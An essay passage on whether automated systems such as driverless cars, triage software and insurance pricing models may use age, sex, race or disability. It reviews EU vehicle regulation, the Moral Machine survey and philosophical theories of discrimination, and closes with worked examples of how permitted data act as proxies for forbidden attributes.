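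The braking requirements in the 2022 regulation also work like this. If a car cuts in front of a bus with standing passengers, the formula for when the bus must avoid a collision assumes that it brakes at 2.4 meters per second squared, presumably because braking harder could throw the passengers to the floor. If a pedestrian or cyclist is in danger, the formula assumes 6, even with passengers standing. Pedestrians and cyclists lack the seat belts and steel body that protect people in a car. Neither braking figure depends on anyone's age or health.

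The narrower reading works well for the cyclist, who is exposed because of the bicycle and is no longer a cyclist after getting off it. But under that reading the child counts only as a pedestrian, so the software has to ignore the extra danger that comes from being six years old.

Wheelchair users are the hardest case. The regulation lists them alongside cyclists and scooter riders among the road users that a car must detect, which suggests that using a wheelchair is a type of road use rather than a personal characteristic. But most wheelchair users have a disability, so a car that treats them differently is in effect treating disabled people differently. Counting them as ordinary pedestrians isn't neutral either if the software assumes that they can jump out of the way.

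An engineer could not avoid these labels by using only physical measurements, such as a person's height and how quickly they can clear the path, because the measurements would be proxies for them. Someone 1.1 meters tall is probably a child, and slow movement is associated with both age and disability. Vulnerability can therefore be separated from personal characteristics when it comes from a vehicle or a situation, but not when it comes from the person's body.

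The annex's wording helps resolve the remaining conflict. The ban uses "shall" and the point on vulnerability uses "should", so the ban ought to prevail when a manufacturer cannot satisfy both. This could lead to more deaths in cases like the shuttle's, but probably not many for now, because software would have to estimate each person's risk of death in a fraction of a second, and the Ethics Commission noted in 2017 that no technology could reliably assess the consequences of a crash. Ignoring age and disability will be harder to justify if those estimates become good.

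### Why the number of victims might count

The Ethics Commission started from a 2006 judgment of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court on a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that the state may not kill innocent passengers to save people on the ground, because this would treat the passengers as mere instruments. The Ethics Commission thought programming a car is different, since nobody yet knows who the victims will be. If the programming reduces every road user's risk equally, it is in everyone's interest in advance, including that of the people who later die because of it. The Ethics Commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which protects everyone but harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

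Suppose a car must hit either one person or a group of three, and everyone is equally likely to be in any of the four positions. If the software picks a path at random, each person has a 1/2 chance of being hit. If it always steers toward the person who is alone, each person's chance before the positions are known falls to 1/4, because only one of the four positions is dangerous.

A rule that spares women does not have this property, because it raises men's risk and every man knows this in advance. The Ethics Commission does not draw this contrast explicitly, but the contrast is a good reason to bar the use of personal features while allowing the number of people to count. This reason is weaker for age because, as with triage, a permanent rule favoring the young would benefit everyone while they are young.

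Despite making this argument, the Ethics Commission refused to conclude that software may sacrifice one person to save several, and said it was wrong without exception for an automated vehicle to kill someone. But if several people were already in imminent danger, it seemed reasonable to the Commission to demand the course that would kill the fewest. On that view, a car might steer toward the smaller of two groups already in danger, but it could not swerve onto a sidewalk and kill a bystander who was safe. The members did not reach full agreement and recommended further study.

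Critics can object that real road users are not equally likely to be in each position. When a car must hit either a group or a person who always cycles alone, the cyclist has a 1/2 chance of being hit under the random rule and is certain to be hit under the rule that favors groups, so it is false that everyone's risk falls equally. A defender could reply that driverless cars will prevent so many crashes that even solitary cyclists will be safer than they are today. That is a reason to allow the cars, but it does not show that these cyclists should accept the rule, since they would be safer still if the cars ignored group size.

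Another objection is that the argument would justify too much. In *The Survival Lottery* (1975), John Harris imagined a society that kills healthy people chosen at random and uses each person's organs to save two or more others. The scheme could lower everyone's risk of early death, yet most people find it appalling. The Ethics Commission can answer that people in a car's path are already in danger, whereas the organ donor was not. But this answer relies on a separate principle about bystanders, so the fall in everyone's risk cannot justify the programming by itself.

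Critics on the other side argue that a government with a duty to protect life should require software to save the larger group. The EU regulation requires driving systems to minimize risks to occupants and other road users, but it does not specify whether this means counting people. This leaves manufacturers largely to settle the old dispute about whether numbers should count, so two approved shuttles could behave differently in the same crash.

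### The Moral Machine survey

The ban on using age conflicts with what many people said they wanted in the largest survey on the subject. For *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad, Sohan Dsouza and colleagues built a website that showed visitors a driverless car with failed brakes and two possible outcomes. In each of 13 scenarios, the visitor chose who would die. The scenarios varied in the characters' age, sex, fitness and social status, how many people were in danger, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The researchers collected almost 40 million decisions from more than two million people in 233 countries and territories.

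The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Respondents were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than elderly ones, though the preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries. Awad and colleagues pointed out that this preference conflicts with Rule 9. They warned that regulators who refuse to give children special status will have to explain why, but did not argue that regulators must follow the survey.

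That is a sensible use of the results. People who find a rule outrageous may refuse to use driverless cars, and delaying their adoption could lead to more deaths if the cars are safer than human drivers. The European Commission also published an expert group's recommendations, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), which did not prescribe an answer to every dilemma and called for public involvement.

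The survey is weaker evidence that the rule should change. Its participants were self-selected visitors to a website, and many were young, educated men. They also had to pick a victim, so anyone who wanted the car to ignore age couldn't say so. In *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added the option of treating people equally, and most participants chose it, including when the potential victims differed in age. A forced choice may still reveal a real inclination, but it doesn't show that people want cars programmed to follow it.

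Harris, who had defended old people's equal claim to life in the debate on triage, objected to the whole approach in *The Immoral Machine* (2020). He argued that agreement among citizens does not make it morally permissible to program cars to kill some people rather than others. The survey supports his argument, because respondents also preferred to spare people of higher social status, such as executives over homeless people, and hardly anyone thinks the law should adopt that preference. Anyone who wants the law to follow the survey on age but not on status needs a reason from outside the survey.

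### What the list of variables can show

To get type approval, a manufacturer must give the national authority a list of all the system's input and sensed variables, with the working range of each and a description of how it affects the car's behavior. The manufacturer must also analyze how the system makes decisions, including in emergency maneuvers. The authority then makes spot checks and can test any requirement in Annex II, including the ban. German law also requires the manufacturer to make a binding declaration that the vehicle meets the technical requirements in section 1e.

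Official guidance does not explain how to apply these checks to the ban. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona et al., 2024) advised manufacturers and authorities on behalf of the EU's Joint Research Centre, but gave no guidance on the section that contains the ban or the section that requires the list of variables. An addendum in early 2025 dealt with safety management and remote operation. A second addendum later that year (Ciuffo, Reich et al., 2025) explained how authorities should sample the manufacturer's evidence, but did not address the ban.

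The list is useful for a car built from separate modules, where one program turns sensor data into a description of the scene, with each object's type, position, size and speed, and another plans a path from that description. An inspector can see whether the planner receives a field for age or a label such as "child". If it does, the manufacturer has to explain what the field does. Otherwise, the inspector still has to ask about size and speed, which can act as proxies, but there are few enough possible proxies to check.

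A system trained end to end has no such description for an inspector to read. A single model learns to turn camera images into steering and braking. If it uses eight color cameras, each with a resolution of 1,280 by 960 pixels, every set of images contains about 29 million numbers. A manufacturer could truthfully list the cameras, the range of pixel values and the car's own speed without mentioning age, sex, skin color or disability, even though all of these may be visible in the images.

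The manufacturer also cannot usefully describe how each variable affects behavior, because the same pixel may show a child's face at one moment and a wall at the next. The list shows that the system receives information about personal characteristics, but not whether that information influences the output or whether the model relies on it internally. Determining internal reliance would require examining the model's internals.

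A model trained to imitate human drivers could learn to treat pedestrians differently by race, and its list of variables would not show whether it had. In *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (2015), Tara Goddard, Kimberly Barsamian Kahn and Arlie Adkins sent Black and white men to cross a street in Portland, Oregon. About twice as many cars passed the Black men before one stopped as passed the white men. The experiment was small and concerned ordinary yielding, not crashes.

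A car can also endanger people of a certain age without considering their age, by failing to detect them. The 2026 amendment on automated parking lets the manufacturer specify the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. If that size is larger than a toddler, toddlers are in more danger. Inspectors can test for this with a toddler-sized dummy, but to test the ban itself they would have to stage the same unavoidable crash repeatedly, on a track or in simulation, and change only who stands in each path.

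After a real crash, an investigator might be unable to tell whether the car had distinguished between a child and an adult, unless the manufacturer kept more records than the law requires. The regulation requires the car to record such things as when an emergency maneuver began and ended, the reason where appropriate, the car's position and the software version. It does not require the car to record the camera images or the system's estimate of who was in each path.

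## Whether it matters what a system ignores if the outcome is the same

Suppose two driverless shuttles would steer the same way in every crash, but only one has a data field for a pedestrian's age. An input rule against using age would make that shuttle illegal and allow the other, although nobody is better or worse off with either. Some philosophers think that using a forbidden fact can be wrong even then. Others think that only the effects on people count, so the rule achieves nothing here. A middle position is that input rules have no value in themselves but change how organizations behave.

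### Two ticket machines

Suppose the pool in *James v Eastleigh*, the British case about free swimming for pensioners, had two ticket machines. The first reads a customer's age and sex, and admits women free from 60 and men free from 65, the state pension ages at the time. The second reads only whether the customer has reached pension age. Every real customer would pay the same at either machine. The machines disagree only about people who could not exist, such as a 61-year-old man who has reached pension age, whom the first would charge and the second would admit free.

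| Customer aged 61 | Could exist? | Machine that reads sex | Machine that reads pension status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, has reached pension age | yes | free | free |
| Man, has not reached pension age | yes | 75p | 75p |
| Man, has reached pension age | no | 75p | free |
| Woman, has not reached pension age | no | free | 75p |

*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) calls a decision biased if changing only the protected features would change it. This tests whether those features influence the output. Changing only a 61-year-old woman's recorded sex makes the first machine charge her, while the second still lets her in free, so only the first machine's decision about her is biased by this definition.

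In *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, Sonna and Grastien (2025) proved that such pairs exist wherever there is an exact proxy. They assume that every feature is a yes-or-no fact, that one feature is protected, and that "background knowledge" lists constraints that all real people satisfy. A feature counts as a proxy if knowing it reveals the protected feature in some context. For example, among 61-year-olds, pension status reveals sex.

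The proof starts with a real person for whom the proxy works. Changing only that person's protected feature gives someone who cannot exist, such as the 61-year-old man who has reached pension age. Reversing any unbiased decision process's decision about that one impossible person creates a biased process, because it treats the real person and the impossible one differently when they differ only in the protected feature. The original and new processes still make the same decisions about every real person.

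If a forbidden fact has an exact proxy, even a complete record of decisions about real people may not show whether a process is biased in this sense. Finding out would require looking inside the system or testing it on a hypothetical person with an impossible combination of traits. The theorem does not show that the difference matters morally. One could equally conclude that the formal test detects something nobody has reason to care about.

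Sonna and Grastien conclude that the usual definition of bias is too narrow. They look at the smallest sets of features that guarantee a decision, which they call explanations. In their example, based on German loan data, a model rates a man named Yahya as a good risk. The explanation leaves out his sex but includes being single and borrowing for a car. No woman in the data has both features, so the explanation fits only men, and Sonna and Grastien count it as proxy discrimination. They still judge the decision fair, because a matching explanation for women leads to the same rating. They add that bias may sometimes be necessary for fairness.

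One of their definitions tests explanations only against real people. An auditor who uses it throughout will always give the same verdict on two processes that make the same decision about every real person. The auditor would pass both ticket machines, since "has reached pension age" also fits men over 65. The House of Lords would presumably have condemned both, because it compared Mr James with a woman of his own age.

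The theorem depends heavily on what counts as impossible. A statute fixed the pension ages, but a single woman can borrow for a car, as the applicant Hawa does in the paper's appendix. With proxies of this kind, two models that produced the same outcome for every past applicant may produce different outcomes for the next one.

### When race affects a decision

In *It's Not the Thought That Counts* (2005), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman discusses a homeowner who refuses to sell to a buyer because the buyer is Black. The owner could permissibly have refused because the buyer had bad credit, or because he had decided to stay in the house. Hellman thinks the effect of race on the decision, rather than the owner's motive, makes this refusal wrong, even if he didn't want race to affect it or notice that it had.

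In the example, the buyer loses the house whether the owner objects to Black buyers or has decided to stay. But the first owner would have sold to a white buyer who made the same offer, and the second would not. Hellman discusses a similar case, in which a pool attendant opens the pool when white swimmers approach and closes it when Black swimmers do. Each opening or closing is permissible taken separately, but the pattern is wrong. These cases show that a single outcome can hide discrimination, but not that anything is wrong when two processes reach the same decision about everyone.

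Hellman's later book, *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), offers a reason that could apply even when the outcome is the same. She argues that treating people differently is wrong when it demeans them, meaning that it expresses the view that they are not of equal worth. A principal who seats Black students on the left of the hall and white students on the right demeans the Black students, even though the seats are equally good. Dividing the hall by surname would produce the same seating if all the Black students happened to have surnames in the first half of the alphabet and all the white students in the second, but it would demean nobody.

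That is a convincing case of a moral difference without a difference in who gets what. However, it depends on the principal announcing the rule, and an exact or nearly exact proxy can demean people just as much as the fact it replaces. In 1910 Oklahoma exempted people from its literacy test for voters if they or their ancestors had been entitled to vote in 1866, when hardly any Black Americans were. The clause was as demeaning as it would have been if it had mentioned race.

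### Treating people as individuals

Benjamin Eidelson's *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) argues that discrimination is wrong in itself when it shows disrespect for someone's standing as a person, which includes being an equal and being autonomous. His *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020) develops the point about autonomy, arguing that people are individuals in a morally important sense because they shape their own lives through their choices. Respecting them as individuals therefore means giving weight to the evidence of those choices. An employer fails to do this if he rejects an applicant over a criminal record and disregards clear evidence that the applicant has reformed.

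Eidelson argues that the duty to treat people as individuals can require a decision-maker to take facts into account, but never to ignore facts that are true and relevant. Judges, by contrast, often take treating people as individuals to mean ignoring their race. In Eidelson's example, a graduate admissions committee wants to know how much initiative each applicant has shown. Finding faculty mentors is a sign of initiative, but professors are more likely to respond to white men who approach them, so the same number of mentors is evidence of more initiative in a Black woman than in a white man. A committee that ignores race and sex will misjudge both applicants.

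On this account, two systems that give everyone the same decision and take proper account of people's choices are equally respectful, even if only one of them reads race. Eidelson qualifies this because some acts are disrespectful only by convention, as failing to make eye contact can be. If people regard being sorted by race as an insult, a system that reads race may insult them even when it changes no decisions. He thinks such conventions have real force but are regrettable when they block valuable policies, and that courts could help weaken them.

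### Whether group facts can justify burdening one person

Another complaint about using race or sex is that it makes one person pay for what others in the group do. Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) examines a version of this complaint that arises in court. In one case, a weaving taxi forces Mrs. Smith off the road at night and she breaks both legs. She can't see its color, but six out of ten taxis in town that night belong to Red Cab and the rest to Green Cab. A civil claim only has to be more probable than not, and a probability of 0.6 meets that standard, but most people are uneasy about making Red Cab pay.

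The unease remains even when the probability is higher. In one hypothetical case, Tice and Simonson, acting separately, shoot at Summers. Tice fires 95 pellets and Simonson fires 5, and a single pellet kills Summers. The probability that it came from Tice's gun is 0.95, but it seems wrong to convict him of murder on that basis.

Thomson suggests that a causal connection is missing. If a witness thought the taxi looked red, that would be "individualized" evidence, because a red taxi would explain what the witness saw. A drunken party for Red Cab's drivers that evening would also count, because it would explain why one of them was weaving across the road. Red Cab's share of the taxis explains nothing about this accident, so a jury that relied on it would be right only by luck.

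Thomson accepts that individualized evidence, such as eyewitness testimony, may be less reliable than some statistics. She also accepts statistics that point to a cause. If an employer's workforce looks very different from the local population, a policy of discrimination could explain both the difference and the refusal to hire a particular applicant. Critics object that all evidence is ultimately statistical, since we trust eyewitnesses only because they are usually right. Thomson can agree, because the statistics then support a causal claim rather than replace it.

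Lewis Ross lists several other explanations that philosophers have proposed. One is that bare statistics are not sensitive to the truth, since six out of ten taxis would have belonged to Red Cab even if a green one had hit Mrs. Smith. Other philosophers deny that there is anything to explain. Krauss (2022), in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, argues that statistics can be enough for liability and even for conviction. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* points out that courts already accept purely statistical evidence in lawsuits over toxic substances.

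Thomson's argument would probably not help a young man who objects to his car insurance premium. His insurer charges him for belonging to a group that crashes more often, and he belongs to that group whether or not he ever crashes. The insurer does not claim that he has crashed. The argument has more force against a benefits agency that stops a family's payments for fraud because similar families often commit it. That agency is treating a statistic as a finding about what this family did.

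Thomson's idea can also distinguish between two systems with identical outcomes. Suppose one lender refuses people who have missed payments, another refuses people who live on certain streets, and both refuse exactly the same people. Her reasoning favors the first lender, because missed payments can help to explain an outcome that an address merely accompanies. But protected attributes can also either help to explain an outcome or merely accompany it. Age and some disabilities can help to cause death in intensive care, so her reasoning gives no ground for barring them from triage. It would give more reason to bar an address that stands in for race.

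### If only the effects count

In *Private Discrimination* (2006), the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen holds that discrimination is bad because of its consequences, and that the worse off the victims are, the worse those consequences are. On this view, the ticket machines are morally equivalent.

Lippert-Rasmussen imagines a world in which men can die at any age up to 70, but no woman dies before she is 1,000. A hospital that can save only one patient prefers the one who has lived less, so it always chooses a man over a woman. He denies that this is sex discrimination, because the doctors don't care about sex itself and would also choose the younger of two men. But when the choice is between a man and a woman, the doctors would save the man whether they looked at dates of birth or at sex, so it would be odd to praise the hospital for using dates of birth.

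*Harmless discrimination* (2015) objects that discrimination can be wrong even if it harms nobody, so no account that looks only at outcomes can be right. Suppose a landlord throws away a woman's application unread because she has a Muslim name. She has already found a better flat and never learns what happened. Most people would still say he wronged her. A defender of the harm-based view can reply that we are reacting to what the landlord would do to the next applicant, who may need the flat. That reply is plausible, and it explains why the reaction fades when two systems make the same decision about everyone.

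A second objection matters more for triage and car crashes. If harming people means making them worse off, it is unclear how discrimination harms someone it kills, since that person no longer exists to be worse off. *Is Discrimination Harmful?* argues that harm-based accounts can explain this only by relying on controversial metaphysical claims, and that their main rivals do not have this problem. One possible answer is to compare the victim's life with the longer life they would otherwise have had. *Harm and Discrimination* (Berndt 2018) defends a harm-based account that compares a victim's actual position with a counterfactual one. But no account of how death harms people can distinguish between two systems under which the same people would die.

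The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives another argument for doubting that a decision-maker's reasons are important. Hellman quotes his example of someone who breaks a promise to make money. Scanlon thinks the act was wrong more fundamentally because the person had promised than because he put profit first. It would have been wrong whatever his reason, though we learn something about him from that reason. Hellman also retells Thomson's case of a doctor who gives a patient a painkiller, hoping it will kill the patient, when the drug is in fact safe. The doctor is wicked, but giving the drug is still the right thing to do.

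In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), Scanlon distinguishes an act's permissibility from its meaning, which is what the agent's reasons imply about the agent's relationship with other people. He thinks those reasons usually affect only the meaning, but he allows exceptions such as racial discrimination, which he thinks can be wrong partly because of what it expresses.

Hellman accepts most of this and still thinks the homeowner acted wrongly. For her, the influence of race is a feature of the decision, just as having made a promise is a feature of the act of breaking it. So the disagreement is about whether that influence can make an act wrong. Someone who breaks a promise usually deprives another person of something they were owed. If two systems decide every case alike, the one that reads race deprives nobody of anything the other would have given them, so Hellman needs a further reason to object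 to it. The available reasons are what the system expresses to people who know about it and what would happen if such systems were common.

### Ruling out a relevant fact

Joseph Raz's idea of an exclusionary reason, from *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), explains how a fact can be relevant and still be off limits. An exclusionary reason is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. In one of his examples, Colin promises his wife that he will make decisions about their son's education only for the sake of the boy's interests. An expensive school might ruin Colin's own plans, and that still matters, but the promise gives him a reason not to act on it. This describes the ban on using sex in insurance better than saying that sex is irrelevant, because claims data show that it is relevant.

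Colin may still find out what the school would cost him, because an exclusionary reason restricts what someone acts on, not what they know. Similarly, New York's ventilator guidelines allow staff to know adults' ages but not to rank them by age. Raz's idea therefore supports a rule about influence or internal reliance more naturally than a rule about inputs.

If there is a valid exclusionary reason against acting on sex, only one of the ticket machines violates it. But something has to create that reason, as Colin's promise did. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz gives a largely instrumental account of when people should obey an authority. They should follow a directive, and stop weighing the considerations it replaces, if they will then do better at what they already had reason to do. On that account, a ban on acting on sex is justified only if it improves decisions over time.

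### Input rules as safeguards

Orchestras often put musicians behind a screen at auditions. Hellman points out that even a fair-minded director has a reason to do this, because people misjudge others by race and sex without noticing. A director who doesn't know which of her judgments are biased cannot correct them one by one, but the screen prevents the bias by hiding the musicians' race and sex. This argument justifies the screen only if it changes who gets hired.

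An input rule can also limit deliberate abuse. A manager who may use race "when it improves predictions" can usually find a prediction that it improves, and a complete ban removes that excuse. A researcher could test this by comparing similar organizations with and without such a ban to see whether the protected group fares better under it. However, input rules suit human judges better than software, because a model can still reproduce past bias through proxies.

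Forbidding a system to use a fact might also increase trust. Patients might be more willing to tell a hospital about a disability if they knew that triage software could not read it. Testing this requires holding outcomes fixed, so researchers could describe the same decisions to two groups, tell only one that the system reads the attribute, and measure how willing each is to use the service or share information. Existing surveys about which facts are fair to use are only weak evidence of what people would do. The trust also has to be deserved. A lender could use the rule to mislead people by advertising that its model has no field for race when the model infers race from addresses.

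There is some evidence that input rules discourage data collection. The EU's unisex directive led many insurers to stop asking about sex. Information that nobody holds cannot leak, and no later government can misuse it. Dutch officials recorded religion in population registers before 1940, and the German occupiers used those registers to find Jews. The drawback, as with the insurers, is that proxies for the missing information become harder to detect.

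The usual objection to this defense is that it gives nobody a reason to follow the rule when breaking it would plainly do more good. Defenders can reply that the people who would judge the exceptions are often the ones whose judgment the rule is meant to replace. That reply is persuasive when someone decides case by case under pressure, but less so when a company can test a model on thousands of past cases and publish the results before using it.

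### Software without attitudes

A learned system may come to depend on sex without anyone having chosen that. This is awkward for Eidelson, who traces the intrinsic wrong of discrimination to disrespect, because disrespect is an attitude and software has no attitudes. If the engineers were careful but missed the problem, there may be nobody whose disrespect the system's decisions could express.

His best reply is to look at the organization. A company that sells a hiring model without checking how it treats women shows that it cares little about their prospects. But then the wrong is the company's carelessness, and two equally careful companies could still end up with different models, only one of which uses applicants' sex.

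Hellman has less trouble here because she already counts an employer who unconsciously marks women down as classifying by sex, and a model can do the same. Her idea of demeaning treatment is harder to apply. A number inside a model, unlike a sign on a door, means nothing to the public until someone discovers what it does. Hellman can reply that an act may demean people who never notice it, but the act's meaning still depends on shared customs, and there are hardly any about the insides of models.

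Harm-based accounts apply to AI without adjustment, since being rejected by biased software harms a job applicant as much as being rejected by a biased manager. Scanlon's approach also applies, because the people who deploy a system have reasons even if the system does not.

### Bans that hurt the people they protect

The views differ less when using the fact would help the people the ban is meant to protect. Wisconsin, for example, let its risk scores use sex so that they would not overstate women's risk. For Lippert-Rasmussen, that is a strong reason to drop the ban unless its wider benefits outweigh the harm it does them. A follower of Raz should agree, because excluding sex makes judges worse at what they already have reason to do. Using sex to correct an error against women does not seem to demean them either.

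Eidelson goes further, saying that ignoring the fact can itself be disrespectful. In the lawsuit over its admissions, Harvard attributed Asian American applicants' lower personal ratings largely to other people, such as high-school counselors who wrote them weaker letters. If that was true, Eidelson argues, Harvard may have wronged these applicants by not adjusting for their ethnicity when it read the letters.

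Defenders of strict blindness can answer that official sorting insults even the people it benefits. Justice Clarence Thomas has written that it "demeans us all". If he means that many people experience it as an insult, the insult has to be weighed against the harm the ban does, and a woman facing extra months in prison could reasonably prefer the insult. If he means that sorting people by race is disrespectful regardless of how anyone feels, he has to explain why it is more respectful to judge an applicant by a letter the reader knows is biased.

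### Chosen ignorance

Suppose the head of a lending team suspects that a new model infers race from addresses and gives Black applicants lower scores. She orders her staff not to collect data on race or run any test that might confirm her suspicion, so that nobody can later prove she knew. A second lender uses the same model and has no reason to suspect it of bias. The two lenders make the same decision about each applicant.

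Eidelson's account explains most directly why the first lender seems worse. This lender treats the applicants' possible complaint as a danger to herself and gives no weight to the loans they may be losing. On Scanlon's view, her motive reveals a flaw in her but does not by itself make the decision impermissible. Refusing to run the test was still wrong, whatever her motive, because her suspicion was a good reason to run it. Hellman would not accept the ignorance she hoped would excuse her, since if race affects the decisions, it does so whether or not anyone knows. The second lender then commits the same wrong, though she deserves much less blame.

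If a lender suspects that its model uses race and refuses to test it, but the suspicion turns out to be false, the harm-based view cannot easily explain why the refusal was wrong. Nobody lost a loan because of race, and the refusal did no damage. A defender of the view can still say that the lender put other people's loans at risk, and that excusing managers who avoid finding out would do a great deal of harm in the long run. American criminal law similarly often treats people who deliberately avoid learning an incriminating fact like people who know it.

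The orchestra director also chooses not to know something, but she deserves praise because her screen stops a musician's sex from affecting the decision. When the lender doesn't collect race data, its model can still use race, and the people who might have caught this no longer can. A law that accepts "we never collected race" as proof of compliance treats the director and the lender alike. Lawmakers could distinguish them by requiring organizations to keep the attribute from whoever or whatever makes the decision, but hold it separately for testing. US mortgage lenders already work under a similar rule.

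## What a learned system does when a fact is removed

The simplest way to follow an input rule is unawareness, which means building the model without the protected attribute and changing nothing else. After *Test-Achats*, for example, a European insurer could delete sex from its pricing formula. But the permitted facts that correlate with sex then carry part of its effect on the price, so premiums still depend partly on a customer's sex. The size of this remaining effect depends on how well the permitted facts predict sex.

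### How permitted facts absorb a forbidden one

Suppose that yearly claims average €600 for men and €400 for women with powerful cars, and €500 for men and €300 for women with weak cars. Men are half of all drivers, but they own 80 percent of the powerful cars and 20 percent of the weak ones. An insurer that knows only the type of car will charge each owner the average cost of everyone who owns that type:

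powerful car: 0.8 × €600 + 0.2 × €400 = €560

weak car: 0.2 × €500 + 0.8 × €300 = €340

The prices differ by €220, but a powerful car adds only €100 to a driver's claims, whether the driver is a man or a woman. The other €120 is an effect of sex. A man's claims cost €200 more than those of a woman with the same car, and the share of men is 60 percentage points higher among owners of powerful cars, which gives 0.6 × €200 = €120. If the insurer put sex back into the model, the charge for a powerful car would fall to €100. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) treats a shift like this as evidence that a fact is acting as a proxy.

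The same thing happens in general. Call the outcome Y, the permitted facts X and the protected attribute D. A model fitted without D estimates the average outcome for people with given permitted facts, which always equals

E[Y | X] = sum over d of E[Y | X, d] × P(d | X)

Here E[Y | X, d] is the expected outcome for someone with permitted facts X and attribute d, and P(d | X) is the probability that someone with those facts has that attribute. The model never receives D, but its predictions depend on P(d | X), which amounts to a guess at D from the permitted facts. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) calls the effect of this guess on prices "indirect discrimination", using the term in a narrower sense than the legal one.

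The equation follows from the rules of probability, so it applies to a neural network as much as to a simple formula. A more flexible model comes closer to the true average, so it reproduces the guess more accurately.

The effect disappears if sex makes no difference to claims once the insurer knows the car, or if the car gives no clue to the driver's sex. The second condition rarely holds when many facts are permitted, because weak clues combine into stronger ones. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) examined a model that predicts communities' crime rates from 90 facts. The single fact most closely associated with race scored 0.73 on the paper's measure, but a combination of 58 facts scored 0.85. Banning the few most obvious proxies would leave most of those 58 facts available to the model.

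### Averaging out the forbidden fact

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed including the protected attribute in the model and then neutralizing it. An insurer would first fit a model on both car and sex. To price a policy, it would predict the customer's claims once as a man and once as a woman, and average the two predictions with the same weights for everyone:

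price(X) = sum over d of E[Y | X, d] × w(d)

The weights w(d) do not depend on X, so the car no longer works as a clue to the driver's sex. If the weights are the shares of men and women among all drivers, a powerful car costs 0.5 × €600 + 0.5 × €400 = €500 and a weak car costs €400. The €100 difference is engine power's own effect.

Lindholm and colleagues define the same price for any kind of model and call it "discrimination-free". Prince and Schwarcz (2020) list legal options for dealing with proxies in AI, including models that isolate the predictive power of permitted facts.

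| Driver | Priced by sex and car | Priced by car alone | Sex averaged out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, powerful car | €600 | €560 | €500 |
| Woman, powerful car | €400 | €560 | €500 |
| Man, weak car | €500 | €340 | €400 |
| Woman, weak car | €300 | €340 | €400 |
| Average man | €580 | €516 | €480 |
| Average woman | €320 | €384 | €420 |

In this example, most women pay more under averaging than under unawareness. Women cost less to insure, and under unawareness those with weak cars keep part of the discount they would have had for being women. The few women with powerful cars fare worst under unawareness, because their prices are close to men's.

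Men still pay €60 more than women on average after the correction, because they own more powerful cars. A price without proxy effects can therefore fail an outcome rule that requires equal average premiums. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) shows that such a price can fail three common statistical definitions of group fairness, even when the protected attribute has no effect on claims once the permitted facts are known. It also notes that requiring prices to be statistically independent of the attribute could stop one insurer from using a fact that its competitor may use, only because their customers differ.

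A rival can also undercut an insurer that averages. Owners of weak cars cost €340 on average but pay €400, so a rival that only deleted sex from its inputs could offer them €350. A regulator who wants insurers to average would probably have to require it of all of them.

Premiums may also fail to cover claims. They cover them in the example, but if men with powerful cars cost €700 instead of €600, equal weights would leave the insurer about 3 percent short. It would have to raise the weight on men from 0.5 to 0.56 to break even. Lindholm and colleagues allow for adjustments like this.

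*Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (2018) describes a simpler version for models that sort people into two classes. The developer trains the model with the protected attribute, then gives everyone the same value for it and shifts all the scores by one constant to restore accuracy. In the insurance example, pricing everyone as a woman and adding €100 would again give prices of €500 and €400.

All these methods need the protected attribute during training, so they comply with a ban on using it to make decisions but not with a ban on collecting it or training with it. European insurers may still record sex, but American lenders outside the mortgage market would have to guess race before they could average it out.

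### How large the effect was for German drivers

Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014), in *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?*, compared unawareness with averaging on 36,362 car-liability contracts from one German insurer in 2011, when insurers could still price by sex. They fitted a formula that reproduced the premiums from the driver's sex, age, car, mileage and other facts. They then averaged sex out of it and compared the result with a formula fitted without sex.

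For drivers in the middle age groups, the two methods gave almost identical premiums. In the simplest version of the formula, leaving out sex raised the yearly charge per kilowatt of engine power from 29.4 to 30.6 cents, a much smaller change than the increase from €100 to €220 in the worked example.

The methods gave different results for young and old drivers, most of all for young women. Women aged 21 to 25 had been paying about €129 less than comparable men. If the insurer had only deleted sex, young women would still have paid significantly less than under averaging. Their cars helped to identify them as women, because men that age drove cars averaging 78 kilowatts, while women's averaged 59.

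The effect was usually small because the correlations were weak. In a simple linear formula with one permitted fact, the share of the direct sex difference that remains when sex is deleted is the square of that fact's correlation with sex. In the worked example, the correlation is 0.6, and charging by sex adds €200 to the gap between the average man's and the average woman's premium. When the insurer deletes sex, €72 of that €200 remains, which is 36 percent, or 0.6 squared. Aseervatham and colleagues got a similar share, about 30 percent, when they simulated a correlation of 0.6. In the German data, the highest correlation was about 0.31, between sex and engine power at ages 21 to 25. On its own, that correlation would preserve only about a tenth of the difference.

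The researchers had too few claims to estimate costs reliably, so they used premiums and assumed that the insurer's prices tracked its costs. They also did not study what insurers charged after the ban. An insurer with more detailed data would probably preserve more of the difference. Aseervatham and colleagues point out that even with the same data, an insurer could strengthen the proxy effect by letting permitted facts interact, for example by charging differently for engine power at different ages.

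### Mortgage lending and flexible models

Lenders that use machine learning often have many more facts about each person. In *The Input Fallacy* (2022), Gillis simulated such a lender using real mortgage applications from the Boston area, each with more than 40 facts. The data do not show who later defaulted, so she generated defaults from a model of which applications lenders had rejected, adjusted to match published default rates.

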